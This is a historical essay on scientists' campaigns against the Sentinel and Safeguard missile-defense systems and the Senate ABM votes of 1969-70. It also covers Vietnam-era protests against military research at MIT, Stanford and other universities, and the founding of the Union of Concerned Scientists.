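Newell Mack, a graduate student in biophysics at the University of Washington, had followed the missile-defense debate for several years. In July 1967 he invited Bethe to speak to a university seminar on conflict, and the group discussed publishing a collection of articles for and against ABM. Johnson's decision came before they could finish it. Instead, they formed an ABM committee within the local branch of the Federation of American Scientists and began briefing the mayor and the citizens' groups.

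Mack noticed that the proposed base was five miles from the centre of Seattle, and wondered whether others were as close to cities. The Army had named only general areas, so he wrote to newspapers and city officials around the country to ask for the exact locations. By early summer 1968 he could tell his congressman, Brock Adams, that at least seven of the first ten sites were very close to population centres. Adams put the findings in the *Congressional Record*. Mack had no clearance and used no secrets, but his results showed that separate local complaints were part of a national pattern.

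The Seattle scientists argued that Spartan's range made a city site unnecessary, that the base would attract an attack (the physicist Ralph Lapp's phrase was "megaton magnet"), and that a warhead might explode by accident. Army spokesmen disputed all three arguments. Senator Henry Jackson, a leading supporter of ABM, then arranged a classified briefing for Edward Stern, a physicist in the group who had a clearance. Stern told his colleagues that he could not give details but that their arguments were right. His report reassured them, although they could not use it as evidence in public.

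By autumn the coalition against the site ranged from the Audubon Society, a conservation group, to the Junior Chamber of Commerce. Jackson eventually conceded that the Army might find another place, though he still supported the system. In December 1968 the Army moved the proposed site to Bainbridge Island, a fashionable residential area in Puget Sound, which left the city's park free of missiles. Residents there also opposed it, as did Thomas Pelly, a Republican congressman who usually supported the military.

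### Argonne: physicists against the Army

Near Chicago, scientists started the protest themselves. They worked at Argonne National Laboratory, which did non-military research for the Atomic Energy Commission. Several physicists there had met over lunch for years to discuss arms control, in a group led by David Inglis, a former chairman of the Federation of American Scientists. In late October 1968 one of them, John Erskine, read in his community newspaper that the Army was considering two missile sites in the western suburbs.

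Some members of the lunch group did not oppose a thin ABM system, but all agreed that nuclear missiles did not belong in a metropolitan area and that residents should have a say. They spent two weeks reading congressional hearings and other published material and telephoning the Sentinel command in Alabama with questions. Erskine and Inglis then contacted friends in newspapers and television. On 15 November Chicagoans woke to two-inch headlines about "A-missile" sites in the suburbs. The Army had not yet issued a press release, so the first account most residents read came from its critics.

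The physicists gave more than a dozen television interviews in the next few weeks and handed out a position paper. They also attended the Army's meetings. At one, someone asked how far from Chicago the base could be without losing effectiveness, and Colonel William Wray declined to answer for security reasons. The Argonne scientists told reporters afterwards that anyone could calculate the distance from Spartan's published range. In January another officer, Colonel Robert Marshall, conceded to Yates that a base in Wisconsin, about 125 miles away by Yates's account, would protect the city just as well.

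On 3 December the village board of Westchester, whose dump was one of the possible sites, held a special meeting. The Army refused to send anyone because the site information was classified, so the hearing was one-sided. Erskine and his colleague John Schiffer spoke, as did the local congressman, who objected to the danger of an accident. Nearly 400 people attended, and all but about 25 raised their hands against the site. The board then voted unanimously against it. A county committee passed a similar resolution the same day after another Argonne physicist, George Stanford, described the effects of an accidental explosion. On 12 December the Army moved the site to Libertyville, north of the city.

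Libertyville was more conservative, and its mayor said residents should trust the professionals. This time the Army sent its most senior people. On 19 December General Alfred Starbird, who managed Sentinel, and John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, flew in from Washington to brief officials and the public. Starbird told them that an accidental nuclear explosion could not happen. Foster admitted that the system might "thicken" into a defense against Soviet missiles. Erskine and others meanwhile handed out a map of the 60 square miles that one warhead could flatten and burn. When the audience asked Starbird and Foster to debate the physicists, they said they had to leave for Washington.

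The physicists stayed and read aloud from the government's handbook on nuclear weapons, which stated that "there is always a possibility" of an accidental explosion. They added that an ABM warhead was harder to make safe than most because it had to be ready to fire at a moment's notice. Clarence Pontius, a township supervisor, had complained that the Argonne scientists did not back up their statements, but within days he was repeating their arguments in the newspapers. The Army then sent a team of officers to tour the county and withdrew them after about a month. In mid-January 1969, one residents' group sued to stop construction.

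Two physicists ran a smaller campaign in Detroit. Near Boston, residents led the campaign because the politically active scientists were too busy travelling to Washington. More than 2,000 people came to an Army briefing in Reading, Massachusetts. The citizens' committee had recruited its own panel, including the former presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner and the former Pentagon weapons analyst George Rathjens. Patrick Friel, a former Army research official who attended, wrote to Foster the next morning that the audience was extremely well informed. He warned that if other towns reacted the same way, Congress might have to cancel the system.

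### Safeguard and the Senate votes

Senator Charles Percy of Illinois was receiving 750 to 1,000 letters a week about ABM, almost all opposed. Chet Holifield, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, had a more personal reason to worry, since he lived half a mile from a proposed site in Los Angeles. In February 1969, Laird halted work on Sentinel pending a review. Spinardi dates the halt to 6 February, while Primack and von Hippel put it at the end of the month.

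On 14 March President Nixon announced that the government would move the bases away from the cities and rename the system Safeguard. Its main purpose was now to protect Minuteman missiles against a Soviet first strike, beginning with two sites in Montana and North Dakota. The full plan had twelve sites and kept the thin defense against China. Safeguard used nearly the same equipment as Sentinel, including radars designed for that system's quite different task. On 20 March the Federation of American Scientists (1969) said it opposed this version too.

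Before 1969, congressional committees had relied mainly on government experts for advice on weapons. From 6 March that year they also heard scientists from outside government, many of whom had recently worked inside it. All four living former presidential science advisers opposed Safeguard, as did Herbert York, who had held Foster's job, and Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. They explained how an attacker could get past the system and pointed out that its radars were easy to destroy. They also stressed that it was more complex than anything built before and could not be tested realistically, objections that computer specialists raised in a campaign of their own. Supporters mostly answered with the Soviet threat, especially the large SS-9 missile, and said engineers could solve any technical problems once the country had committed itself to the system.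 Primack and von Hippel call the result "less a debate than a standoff".

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved deployment by only 10 votes to 7. According to Canada Declassified's *30 June 1969*, the Canadian ambassador reported that most commentators could not remember an earlier minority report against a major defense system. On the Senate floor, Harry Byrd of Virginia argued that the SS-9 could destroy American missiles in their silos, that a defense took years to build, and that Safeguard would strengthen Nixon in arms talks. He noted that scientists disagreed about whether the system could work, but gave the benefit of the doubt to those who thought it could, since Americans had just landed on the moon. The Congressional Record (1969) shows that Stuart Symington of Missouri replied that the radar was unsuited to defending silos and vulnerable even to smaller Soviet missiles,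 and that a few more SS-9s would cancel any benefit. His objections closely followed those of the scientists. Jackson complained that the Senate had spent much time on technical matters and too little on the nature of the adversary.

The Senate's ABM votes were more complicated than the common account, in which Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie to approve Safeguard on 6 August 1969. The earliest vote for comparison came in June 1968, before the Chicago protests, when the Senate rejected a one-year delay in ABM spending (*90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469*, in Voteview's database of congressional votes).

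| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Voteview roll call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 1968 | Cooper: no ABM money before July 1969 | 34 | 52 | Senate 469 |
| 6 August 1969 | Smith: no money for Safeguard, including research | 11 | 89 | Senate 53 |
| 6 August 1969 | Smith, revised: the same, but protecting research on other systems | 50 | 50 | Senate 54 |
| 6 August 1969 | Cooper and Hart: research allowed, no deployment or site preparation | 49 | 51 | Senate 55 |
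| 7 August 1969 | McIntyre: continue Safeguard, but buy no operational missiles | 27 | 70 | Senate 56 |
| 12 August 1970 | Hughes: no money for the first two sites | 33 | 62 | Senate 482 |
| 12 August 1970 | Cooper: no money for additional sites | 47 | 52 | Senate 483 |

The tie came on the second amendment by Margaret Chase Smith, a Maine Republican. Her first version had failed badly because it also banned research, which most opponents wanted to continue, as Senator Edmund Muskie did in the Congressional Record. Agnew voted against the revised version, but it would have failed on the tie anyway because an amendment needs a majority. Agnew did not vote on the opposition's main proposal, by John Sherman Cooper and Philip Hart, which lost by two votes.

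The opponents never won a floor vote on deployment, but they had come much closer than in 1968. It is unclear whether the hearings caused this shift. On 10 March, four days after the outside scientists began to testify, a White House adviser estimated that even a modified system would lose in the Senate by 58 to 42. If he was right, most of the shift had already happened, and the administration won votes back during the months of expert testimony. But he may have exaggerated the risk of defeat, because he was urging Nixon to make a maximum effort.

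### Disputes over the experts' conduct

The Argonne physicists faced a charge of scaremongering. They knew that an accidental nuclear explosion was very unlikely, and most anti-ABM scientists considered the arms race a much greater danger. Inglis acknowledged using the accident to "wake people up". The physicists answered that even a small chance of catastrophe mattered when the system brought no benefit, and that such a catastrophe might be as likely as a missile attack on Chicago. They had no good way to estimate either probability. But they were right that such an explosion was possible, and Starbird overstated his case. Yates pointed out that the Defense Department's own leaflet called the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident "essentially nil", which is weaker than impossible.

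The strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who had testified for Safeguard, made a more formal complaint. He asked the Operations Research Society of America to examine how experts had behaved in the 1969 debate. Operations research applies mathematics to military and business decisions. The dispute centred on calculations of how many of the roughly 1,000 Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet first strike. Rathjens had told the Senate that about a quarter, or 250, would survive. Wohlstetter calculated about 5 percent, or 50, which made a defense look much more urgent.

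The society published its report in September 1971 and largely sided with Wohlstetter. It criticised Rathjens, Wiesner and the physicist Steven Weinberg for misleading or mistaken analysis. The three had refused to take part, objecting that the inquiry examined a narrow calculation and left out the most important questions, including whether Safeguard would work. Some of the society's own members also thought it should not judge a political controversy. Paul Doty, who led the American side of the private talks with Soviet scientists, wrote about the affair in the journal *Minerva* in 1972, asking in his title whether investigations could improve scientific advice.

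The society had a point, because a scientist who gives Congress a number should be able to defend it. But if fewer missiles would survive, that shows only that Minuteman needed protection, not that Safeguard could provide it. Internal government papers that Spinardi found in the Nixon archives support the opponents on whether Safeguard could protect the missiles. In one analysis, the Army projected that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the administration that Safeguard would meet its specifications but contribute very little to its military missions.

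Officials did not share these doubts with the public. On 11 March 1969, Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, passed on his committee's view that Safeguard "can't really do the job". Six days later, according to a chronology in the Congressional Record, he wrote to Nixon that it was a "sound and reasonable approach". Pat Buchanan, a Nixon aide, proposed releasing secret data on Soviet and Chinese forces when it would most embarrass the critics, and Henry Kissinger's military assistant objected to such tactics. Kissinger sent a colleague a list of scientists who probably favoured ABM, titled "List of Scientists Who Have Unbiased Views on the ABM". The operations researchers had judged only public testimony, so they could not compare it with what officials wrote to one another.

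### The 1972 treaty and the North Dakota site

In 1970 Nixon asked for money to build a third site and prepare five more. Many senators were angry, because the administration had promised in 1969 to show that the technology worked before expanding the system. Scientists testified that nobody had answered their criticisms and that China had still not tested a missile able to reach the United States. The Armed Services Committee, which generally favoured military programmes, approved two additional sites to protect Minuteman but refused four meant mainly to defend against China. The full Senate narrowly agreed, after a White House aide showed wavering members a telegram in which the chief American negotiator said that the arms talks depended on it.

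Those talks, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), had begun in November 1969. In April 1970 the American delegation offered to limit each side to one ABM site around its capital, and the Soviet Union promptly accepted. The offer suited the Soviets, who already had such a system around Moscow, but the US Senate would not pay for one around Washington. The Americans later proposed a complete ban, and then a deal allowing the United States four sites at missile fields and the Soviet Union one site around Moscow. For a while all three offers were open at the same time.

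The ABM Treaty, signed on 26 May 1972, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, one near the capital and one at a field of intercontinental missiles, with a total of 200 interceptors per country. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site and 100 interceptors each. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept its Safeguard site near Grand Forks, North Dakota.

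Grand Forks became fully operational at the end of September 1975. On 2 October the House voted to deactivate it, after Defense Department officials confirmed that a Soviet attack could overwhelm it. The Senate agreed in November but let the site's long-range radar keep running, and the Army withdrew the system in February 1976. Safeguard had cost more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars. Opponents had wrongly feared in 1969 that a first deployment would create unstoppable pressure for more.

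### What stopped the system

Residents' fear of nearby warheads explains the move from Sentinel to Safeguard better than anything else. Two presidents had heard the technical objections from their advisers, but work on deployment stopped only after suburban residents protested. The scientists deserve part of the credit, because many residents would have known little about the sites or the risks without them. Primack and von Hippel credit the Argonne group most. They cite a Defense Department study of editorials, which found that newspapers that had supported Sentinel began to oppose it when the Chicago protest started, led by "a group of nuclear physicists".

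Half the Senate still opposed Safeguard in August 1969, even though the bases were by then going to remote parts of Montana and North Dakota, so fear of local accidents cannot explain the opposition. By then the scientists were supplying senators with most of their arguments, and the committee's refusal to fund the China sites in 1970 matches what the witnesses had told it. But other things had also changed, and nobody can separate the various influences with any precision. The Vietnam War had made some senators much less willing to trust the Pentagon. Symington, who calculated that he had voted for almost a trillion dollars of military spending since 1945, spoke of inflation and hungry children. J. William Fulbright connected military spending with unrest in the ghettos and the universities, some of which had stopped work in March to protest against military research. Byrd noted pointedly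 that the Senate had approved ABM under a Democratic president and was now being asked to do so under a Republican.

The evidence on how Congress affected the treaty is better. Laird testified in 1972 that he had accepted the limits because, after three and a half years of trying, he had concluded that Congress would never authorise the full system. His testimony shows that domestic opposition reduced what Nixon could hope to build, and so what he gave up by signing. The evidence on the test-ban petition includes no such statement from a decision-maker.

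Nixon later claimed that he had wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip all along, and Wiesner recalled hearing this from him just after the announcement. Spinardi doubts that this was his only motive, since Nixon kept pressing for the defense against China even when it lost him votes. Whatever his motives, the Soviet Union did agree to limits while the United States was building a system. If one more senator had supported Smith's second amendment and the House had agreed, American negotiators would have had much less to trade. But the House probably would not have agreed. That October, it voted 270 to 93 against a motion to cut ABM research money, according to Voteview.

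## Vietnam-era protests against military research

On 4 March 1969, two days before outside scientists began to testify against missile defense in Congress, students and professors at MIT and several other universities stopped their research for a day. Many of them opposed the Sentinel missile defense system, but they were also protesting against the Vietnam War and military research at universities. Sentinel's opponents needed votes in the Senate, while the campus protesters could put pressure on the universities where they worked or studied.

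### What the protesters objected to

Some professors did classified research in ordinary departments, and some universities ran large laboratories where full-time engineers developed military systems. MIT had two: Lincoln Laboratory, which began in 1951 with work on air defense, and the Instrumentation Laboratory, which the engineer Charles Stark Draper founded in the 1930s.

The Instrumentation Laboratory designed the guidance systems for the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon submarine missiles. It specialised in inertial guidance, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers inside a missile track its changes in direction and speed, so the missile needs no radio signal that an enemy could jam. The Pentagon provided about $27 million a year, half the laboratory's budget, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*. The laboratory also guided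 the Apollo astronauts to the moon. *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), a history that the laboratory published, describes Apollo's inertial measurement unit as a Polaris design with minor modifications. Anyone who wanted to keep the laboratory's civilian work and drop its military work would have had to separate two uses of nearly the same equipment.

Universities were also members of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that studied weapons for the Pentagon. IDA administered Jason, a group of academic scientists, mostly physicists, who spent part of each summer on classified military problems.

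Columbia University belonged to the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), and Columbia's president sat on its board. In April 1968 students occupied five Columbia buildings, demanding that the university leave IDA and stop building a gymnasium in a public park next to Harlem. After a week the police cleared the buildings and arrested about 700 people. Columbia gave up both the gymnasium and its IDA membership. IDA then replaced its member universities with individual trustees and kept working for the Pentagon, so the protest had almost no effect on the research.

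### Strike or stoppage at MIT

In the autumn of 1968 three physics graduate students, Ira Rubenzahl of MIT and two visitors from Cornell, Joel Feigenbaum and Alan Chodos, discussed what would happen if scientists refused to do research until the war ended. They soon scaled the idea back to a one-day stoppage. Murray Eden, an electrical engineer who helped plan the event, tells its history in *March 4* (Allen, 1970), the published record of its talks. He concedes that even a complete halt to basic research would have had "little economic force", because the industries that supplied the war would have kept running.

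Chodos recalled in Inside Higher Ed (2019) that scientists were in great demand at the time and that the stoppage was a symbolic warning of what the country would lose without them. But by 1968 there were already more physicists than job openings, so they had less leverage than in 1945.

The students took a draft statement to Kurt Gottfried, a visiting professor of physics, who rewrote it. Eden lists 48 faculty signers, while the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968) lists 50, including the heads of the biology, chemistry and physics departments. The signers wrote that the government's actions in Vietnam had "shaken our confidence in its ability to make wise and humane decisions". An earlier draft suggested they had lost confidence in it altogether.

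The statement contained five proposals. The signers would continuously examine government policy on science and technology, and look for ways to turn research from military technology towards environmental and social problems. They would ask students to think about these issues before helping to build destructive weapons. They would oppose antiballistic missiles, a larger nuclear arsenal, and chemical and biological weapons. Finally, they would explore how scientists and engineers could organise politically. As a first step, they asked colleagues to stop research at MIT on 4 March. In the statement, the signers did not mention the Instrumentation Laboratory or ask MIT to give up any contract.

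Through their own group, the Science Action Coordinating Committee (SACC), the students made a more specific demand that MIT either divest itself of its laboratories for classified research or convert them to unclassified civilian work, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week Eight Reading Guide* (2019). Most of the professors did not want to endanger MIT, even symbolically, and some of the students thought them timid and too concerned with their own status.

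In January 1969 the students drafted an open letter to Lee DuBridge, President Nixon's science adviser, who had said that universities should help the Defense Department in one way or another. The professors would not let the letter go out in the name of everyone who had signed the March statement, so SACC collected signatures separately. Then a headline in *Science* magazine called the plan a "research strike". By Chodos's account, he had promised the magazine's reporter an exclusive, and told him to publish quickly when a local newspaper was about to print the news. Someone other than the reporter wrote the headline. Three professors wrote to *Science* to say there would be no strike.

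The word "strike" mattered because people strike against an employer, and these professors wanted to protest against the government. The administration was uneasy even about a stoppage. MIT's *Minutes of the Academic Council* (1969) record that several administrators thought some of the listed sponsors had never approved the draft and would object to stopping work. The organisers agreed to take MIT's name off their letterhead. They also agreed to split into two groups, with SACC running the students' sessions and the professors forming the Union of Concerned Scientists to run theirs. Eden writes that cooperation became easier once the two groups no longer had to agree on everything.

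Other professors opposed the stoppage but not the discussion. In *Public Statement*, Abkowitz, Bloomfield and colleagues (1969) argued that a stoppage implied its organisers had already judged the questions they proposed to examine. They also argued that it suggested MIT's research was antisocial, although most of it was pure research or had useful civilian aims. They added that research takes years or decades and cannot be turned on and off "like a faucet". The first objection was fair, because the December statement had already condemned several weapons. The second was accurate about the campus but did not account for the special laboratories, where much of the military work took place. The 18 signers said they spoke for a large part of the faculty, but nobody could check this because the organisers had dropped the idea of a poll to avoid making colleagues choose sides.

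In February the two sides discussed replacing the stoppage with an official MIT convocation. 4 March would then have been a holiday, and nobody would have needed to stop work in protest. But the programme would have been more neutral, and the professors realised that they were negotiating without the students who had started the movement. Bunk's *Speaking Truth to Power*, a review of the anniversary edition of the 4 March talks, states that the faculty persuaded the administration to endorse a day of reflection, and that this weakened the strike. Eden's account is probably more reliable on this point because he took part in the planning. He reports that the negotiations failed and that the published statement kept its call to stop work.

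On the day, an audience of about 1,200 filled MIT's main auditorium. Hans Bethe, who had written the best-known technical critique of Sentinel, spoke about antiballistic missiles, and other speakers covered chemical and biological weapons, the draft and the responsibility of intellectuals. Feigenbaum complained that academic liberals wanted the United States to leave Vietnam but did little to bring it about. The organisers added a Saturday session for people who objected to stopping work on a weekday. Eden wrote a year later that nobody could yet claim the events had been especially influential.

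### The removal of Draper and the November blockade

The protests then turned to the Instrumentation Laboratory. In April 1969 MIT's president, Howard Johnson, appointed a 22-member panel to review both special laboratories. It recommended that MIT keep them and shift their work towards domestic and social problems. According to Time's *Universities*, every member thought Poseidon unsuitable for a university laboratory because work on the missile had moved beyond basic research. But they disagreed about vertical-takeoff aircraft. The majority thought these could speed up travel between cities, while the linguist Noam Chomsky, a panel member, argued that governments would mainly use them to put down insurgencies.

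That autumn MIT's governing corporation decided to accept no new contracts for weapons or weapons development, though MIT would still advance technologies with "defense applications". Draper objected. He said he had nothing against a laboratory for urban problems, but asked, "why tear down what we've already built up?" He also predicted that some researchers would leave for better-paid work elsewhere. The *Harvard Crimson* reported that he was retiring, but Draper told the *New York Times*, "I was fired." Unlike most of those who lost posts or clearances in the earlier cases, Draper had defended weapons work. The laboratory later reinstated him, and he remained an important presence there until he died in 1987.

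On 22 October, more than 95 percent of voting faculty chose to keep the laboratories provisionally, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* (1969). Johnson announced that the laboratory's Polaris and Poseidon contract would not be renewed and that a standing committee would advise him on new contracts. He also warned that MIT might have to cut all ties with the laboratories if it could not find enough civilian money.

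Money was the main obstacle to conversion. A week later the November Action Coalition, an alliance of radical groups, gave reporters a private memorandum to Johnson from Charles Miller, the civil engineer who was to succeed Draper. It concerned a planned $1 million grant from the Ford Foundation to help convert the laboratories, less than 4 percent of what the Instrumentation Laboratory received from the Pentagon each year. MIT's main centre for civilian research, the Urban Systems Laboratory, was $500,000 short. *M. I. T. Labs to Continue War Research, Says NAC* (Sternhell, 1969) reported that Miller warned against neglecting it while giving a "misleading illusion" of conversion. The radicals called this proof of fraud. Miller denied it and complained that someone had stolen the memorandum, and one of the coalition's leaders admitted that it had come from Johnson's office. The memorandum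 shows that the man in charge of conversion doubted this way of paying for it, but not that MIT meant to deceive anyone.

In November, 375 protesters blocked an entrance to the laboratory for three hours, until several hundred police officers, some with shotguns and dogs, dispersed them. Later, students protesting the expulsion of Michael Albert, the anti-war student president, broke down the door of Johnson's office. Three students went to prison after this, according to a caption in Knight (2018), *Why Smash MIT?*. In May 1970 Johnson announced that MIT would give up the Instrumentation Laboratory but keep Lincoln, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M.I.T. Gives Up Control of I-Labs*. MIT's vice-president for research said that Lincoln's work was "not so close to the hardware".

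The *Bunk* review credits the students' direct action with this decision and gives the March talks little weight. The timing only partly supports this, because Johnson had raised the possibility of separation in October, before the blockade, although radical groups had already announced confrontations by then. *Chomsky on War Research at MIT*, a critical account, quotes Johnson as saying years later that the review panel had been a way of taking "the steam out of the lab situation". If the quotation is accurate, the president confirmed that protest had led to the review. Protest made the old arrangement hard to keep, and the shortage of civilian money then made separation easier than conversion.

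### What separation changed

MIT renamed the Instrumentation Laboratory after Draper and made it a separate division. On 1 July 1973 it became an independent nonprofit corporation. MIT no longer owned a laboratory that designed missile guidance, and its president no longer had to decide which weapons contracts were acceptable.

The laboratory stayed in the Navy's programme, whatever the end of the Polaris and Poseidon contract meant in 1969. Morgan and colleagues write that it has designed the guidance for every generation of the Navy's submarine missiles, including Poseidon's successor, Trident. Draper's *50 Years as an Independent Engineering Innovation Nonprofit* (2023) still describes national security as the laboratory's mission and strategic deterrence as part of its work.

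MIT also kept many of its connections to the Draper Laboratory. Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* cites the laboratory's 1979 annual report, according to which a third of its directors were affiliated with MIT. More than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there in the previous year. The MIT catalogue described the work as guidance for "aerospace and marine vehicles", while the annual report listed Trident I and cruise missiles. A graduate student complained that students should know more about the moral implications of the work before they joined. The December statement had asked students to consider those implications, but the laboratory's separation from MIT had made the information harder to find on campus. Local residents picketed the laboratory every Monday.

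During Apollo, half of the laboratory's more than 2,000 employees had worked on NASA contracts. By 1979 the laboratory called strategic systems for the Air Force and Navy its "principal endeavor". The end of the moon landings would have reduced its share of civilian work whoever owned it, so separation alone cannot explain the shift toward military work.

MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which remained a military laboratory. According to MIT News, a committee that MIT formed in 1986 found that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defense programme of the 1980s, sponsored a "major fraction" of Lincoln's work but only a minor fraction of research on campus. MIT still manages the laboratory for the Defense Department, and the encyclopedia entry *MIT Lincoln Laboratory* gives its fiscal 2024 budget as $1 billion. The rules stayed strict on campus, where another MIT committee advised in 2002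 against providing facilities for classified materials, MIT News reported.

### Stanford

Stanford's dispute began in 1966, when the administration admitted that the university's electronics laboratories had been doing a surveillance study for the CIA for eight years. Fifty students and faculty members picketed the administrative offices. Frederick Terman, the engineer who had built up Stanford's military research, defended it on the grounds that academic freedom included a professor's right to do classified work (Leslie, 1993, *The Cold War and American Science*). He added that Harvard publicly banned such work but let its professors do it as consultants or through joint programmes with MIT. A faculty committee spent a year on the question and largely endorsed existing practice.

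The protesters were even more concerned about the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research company the university had set up in 1946 to help regional industry. Commercial clients did not pay enough, so SRI turned to the military. By 1969 it held $28.7 million in military contracts, compared with the university's $16.4 million, and it had studied chemical weapons and counterinsurgency in Thailand.

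Columbia's example worried Stanford's acting president, who appointed a committee of professors and students to study the university's connection to SRI. Most members wanted to sell SRI with binding restrictions on chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control of SRI and change its research, which they argued a sale would not do. On 9 April 1969, while officials were still deliberating, protesters occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where most of the university's classified work took place. They stayed for nine days and used the lab's printing shop to publish what they learned about that work.

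On 18 April about 8,000 people attended an outdoor meeting and voted to commend the occupiers for drawing attention to the research. The engineering school promised to stop accepting classified contracts, and on 24 April the academic senate effectively banned classified research from campus. This met one of the protesters' main demands almost in full, within three weeks of their making it. Because a committee had earlier defended the old policy and the ban came so soon after the occupation, the decision is hard to explain without the protest.

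The trustees rejected the other demands. On 13 May they decided to sell SRI without restrictions, arguing that special limits would cripple it. SRI's employees had also opposed restrictions. That autumn one of Stanford's classified electronics laboratories closed. Because of the campus ban, 25 of its staff moved with $800,000 in contracts to SRI, which the university was about to stop controlling.

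### Jason and the Wisconsin bombing

Protesters targeted individual members of Jason. In a study in the summer of 1966, the group had concluded that bombing was not stopping North Vietnam from supplying the war in the south, and had proposed a barrier of electronic sensors and mines across the supply routes instead. The Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the war that newspapers published in 1971, made the study widely known. In 1972 protesters occupied Columbia's physics building, where several members worked, and protesters in Paris prevented Murray Gell-Mann, a Jason member and Nobel laureate in physics, from lecturing.

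Members could answer that they had tried to reduce the bombing, and that officials would listen only to insiders. Richard Garwin, Bethe's co-author on Sentinel, belonged to Jason and drew on what he knew from government work when he criticised missile defense. The barrier supports this argument poorly, however. It was meant to replace an air campaign, but the government kept bombing and used the sensors to choose targets in Laos, which made that part of the bombing more efficient. The harassment had no clear effect on policy. Jason continued, and in 1973 it moved from IDA to SRI, which by then was independent of Stanford.

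Protest turned deadly at the University of Wisconsin in Madison on 24 August 1970, when four men exploded a van full of fertiliser and fuel oil outside the building that housed the Army Mathematics Research Center. They had chosen an hour when they expected the building to be empty, but the explosion killed Robert Fassnacht, a 33-year-old physicist who was working through the night, and injured several other people. Fassnacht had no connection with the Army centre, and the bomb damaged the physics department more than the centre. The centre survived the attack, which turned many sympathisers away from the movement.

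### Science for the People

In 1968 the American Physical Society's members voted against letting the society take positions on public issues. Early in 1969 several physicists, among them Charles Schwartz of Berkeley, formed a separate group at the society's meeting in New York. The group later took the name of its magazine, *Science for the People*. Its members rejected the approach of Jason and the presidential advisers, and were sceptical of professors who testified to Congress. Members thought that scientists who gave officials better technical advice helped those officials pursue the same aims more effectively.

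They tried to organise scientists as workers and to offer technical help to community groups and unions. They also disrupted scientific meetings and circulated a pledge to do no war research. In 1972, members in Berkeley published a pamphlet on Jason that named participants and examined their reasons for taking part. The Vietnam barrier supports the group's criticism of expert advice, but the campaign against Safeguard counts against it. In that campaign, former insiders gave senators arguments that helped to limit a weapon, which they could not have done if they had refused all contact with government. The group had no comparable effect on a weapons decision, but it was concerned instead with who controls research and who benefits from it. The original organisation lasted until 1989.

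### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress also limited Pentagon-funded research at universities, for its own reasons. Senator Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, thought civilian agencies should pay for research without a military purpose. His amendment became Section 203 of the defense legislation for fiscal 1970 and restricted the Pentagon to funding research clearly related to military needs. Congress loosened the wording a year later.

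In May 1970 Physics Today's *"Section 203" Compounds Research-Funding Squeeze* described the early effects. The Air Force cut its annual support for MIT's magnet laboratory from $2.4 million to $1.8 million, which left almost nothing for graduate students or visiting researchers. Lincoln Laboratory's Haystack radio telescope was due to lose its entire budget of about $1.5 million and faced closure on 1 July. At the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, a 20 percent shortfall meant losing about half the scientific output, because most of the money went on fixed costs. Congress had not given the National Science Foundation enough money to replace what the Pentagon withdrew. Other agencies were cutting budgets too, so Section 203 caused only part of the damage.

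The law threatened the open research that many protesters had wanted to protect or expand, but it did not affect missile guidance, which had an obvious military purpose. It also weakened scientists' familiar defense that the Pentagon was simply a generous patron of basic science. Stanford students had compared professors' descriptions of about a hundred Defense Department contracts with the department's own, and found that the professors described broad scientific questions while the department described military applications. The Army's chief scientist told the students that basic research, "like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder".

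### Complicity and influence

Supporters of divestment said that a university should not take part in building weapons. In *A Report from the Front*, Brooks asked whether a university endorses the deployment of missiles with several warheads if its laboratory helps to develop them. A university that owns the laboratory and approves its contracts can hardly claim to be neutral, and selling the laboratory does end that responsibility.

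Divestment reduced the universities' formal responsibility for military research much more than their practical involvement in it. MIT still supplied Draper Laboratory with students and directors, and it kept Lincoln Laboratory. Stanford agreed to sell SRI for 1 percent of SRI's gross revenues each year, up to a total of $25 million. At SRI's 1969 revenue of $58 million, that would bring in $580,000 a year, so Stanford could have kept receiving a share of SRI's income, much of it military, for about four decades.

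Both administrators and radicals made the opposing argument, that a university loses its power over a laboratory's work when it sells the laboratory. MIT could indeed refuse new weapons contracts for the Instrumentation Laboratory in the autumn of 1969 but not after 1973. But neither MIT nor Stanford showed that it could redirect a laboratory of this size to civilian work. The Pentagon offered tens of millions of dollars a year, the known alternative at MIT was a $1 million grant, and SRI's employees did not want to convert. Redirecting such a laboratory would have required a civilian customer as large as NASA had been during Apollo. Even if MIT had kept the laboratory and enforced its ban, the Navy could have hired the same engineers through a company, much as Stanford's researchers took their contracts to SRI.

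## The Union of Concerned Scientists after 1969

The students at MIT had pushed hardest against the university's weapons laboratories, but the professors who split from them founded the organisation that lasted, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS). The new group handed out a statement of its aims on 4 March 1969, the day of the research stoppage. Gottfried (1969), in *Beyond March 4*, argued on the founders' behalf that secrecy and technical complexity were weakening democracy, because neither voters nor Congress could examine decisions on which millions of lives depended. He proposed a moderate remedy, assuming that the existing political and legal system could still control dangerous technology if scientists entered politics and explained what the technology could do. He asked them for a "concerted and continuing effort" on the nuclear arms race, on damage to the climate and ecosystems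 from pollution, and on the more distant prospect of genetic manipulation.

### From air pollution to reactors

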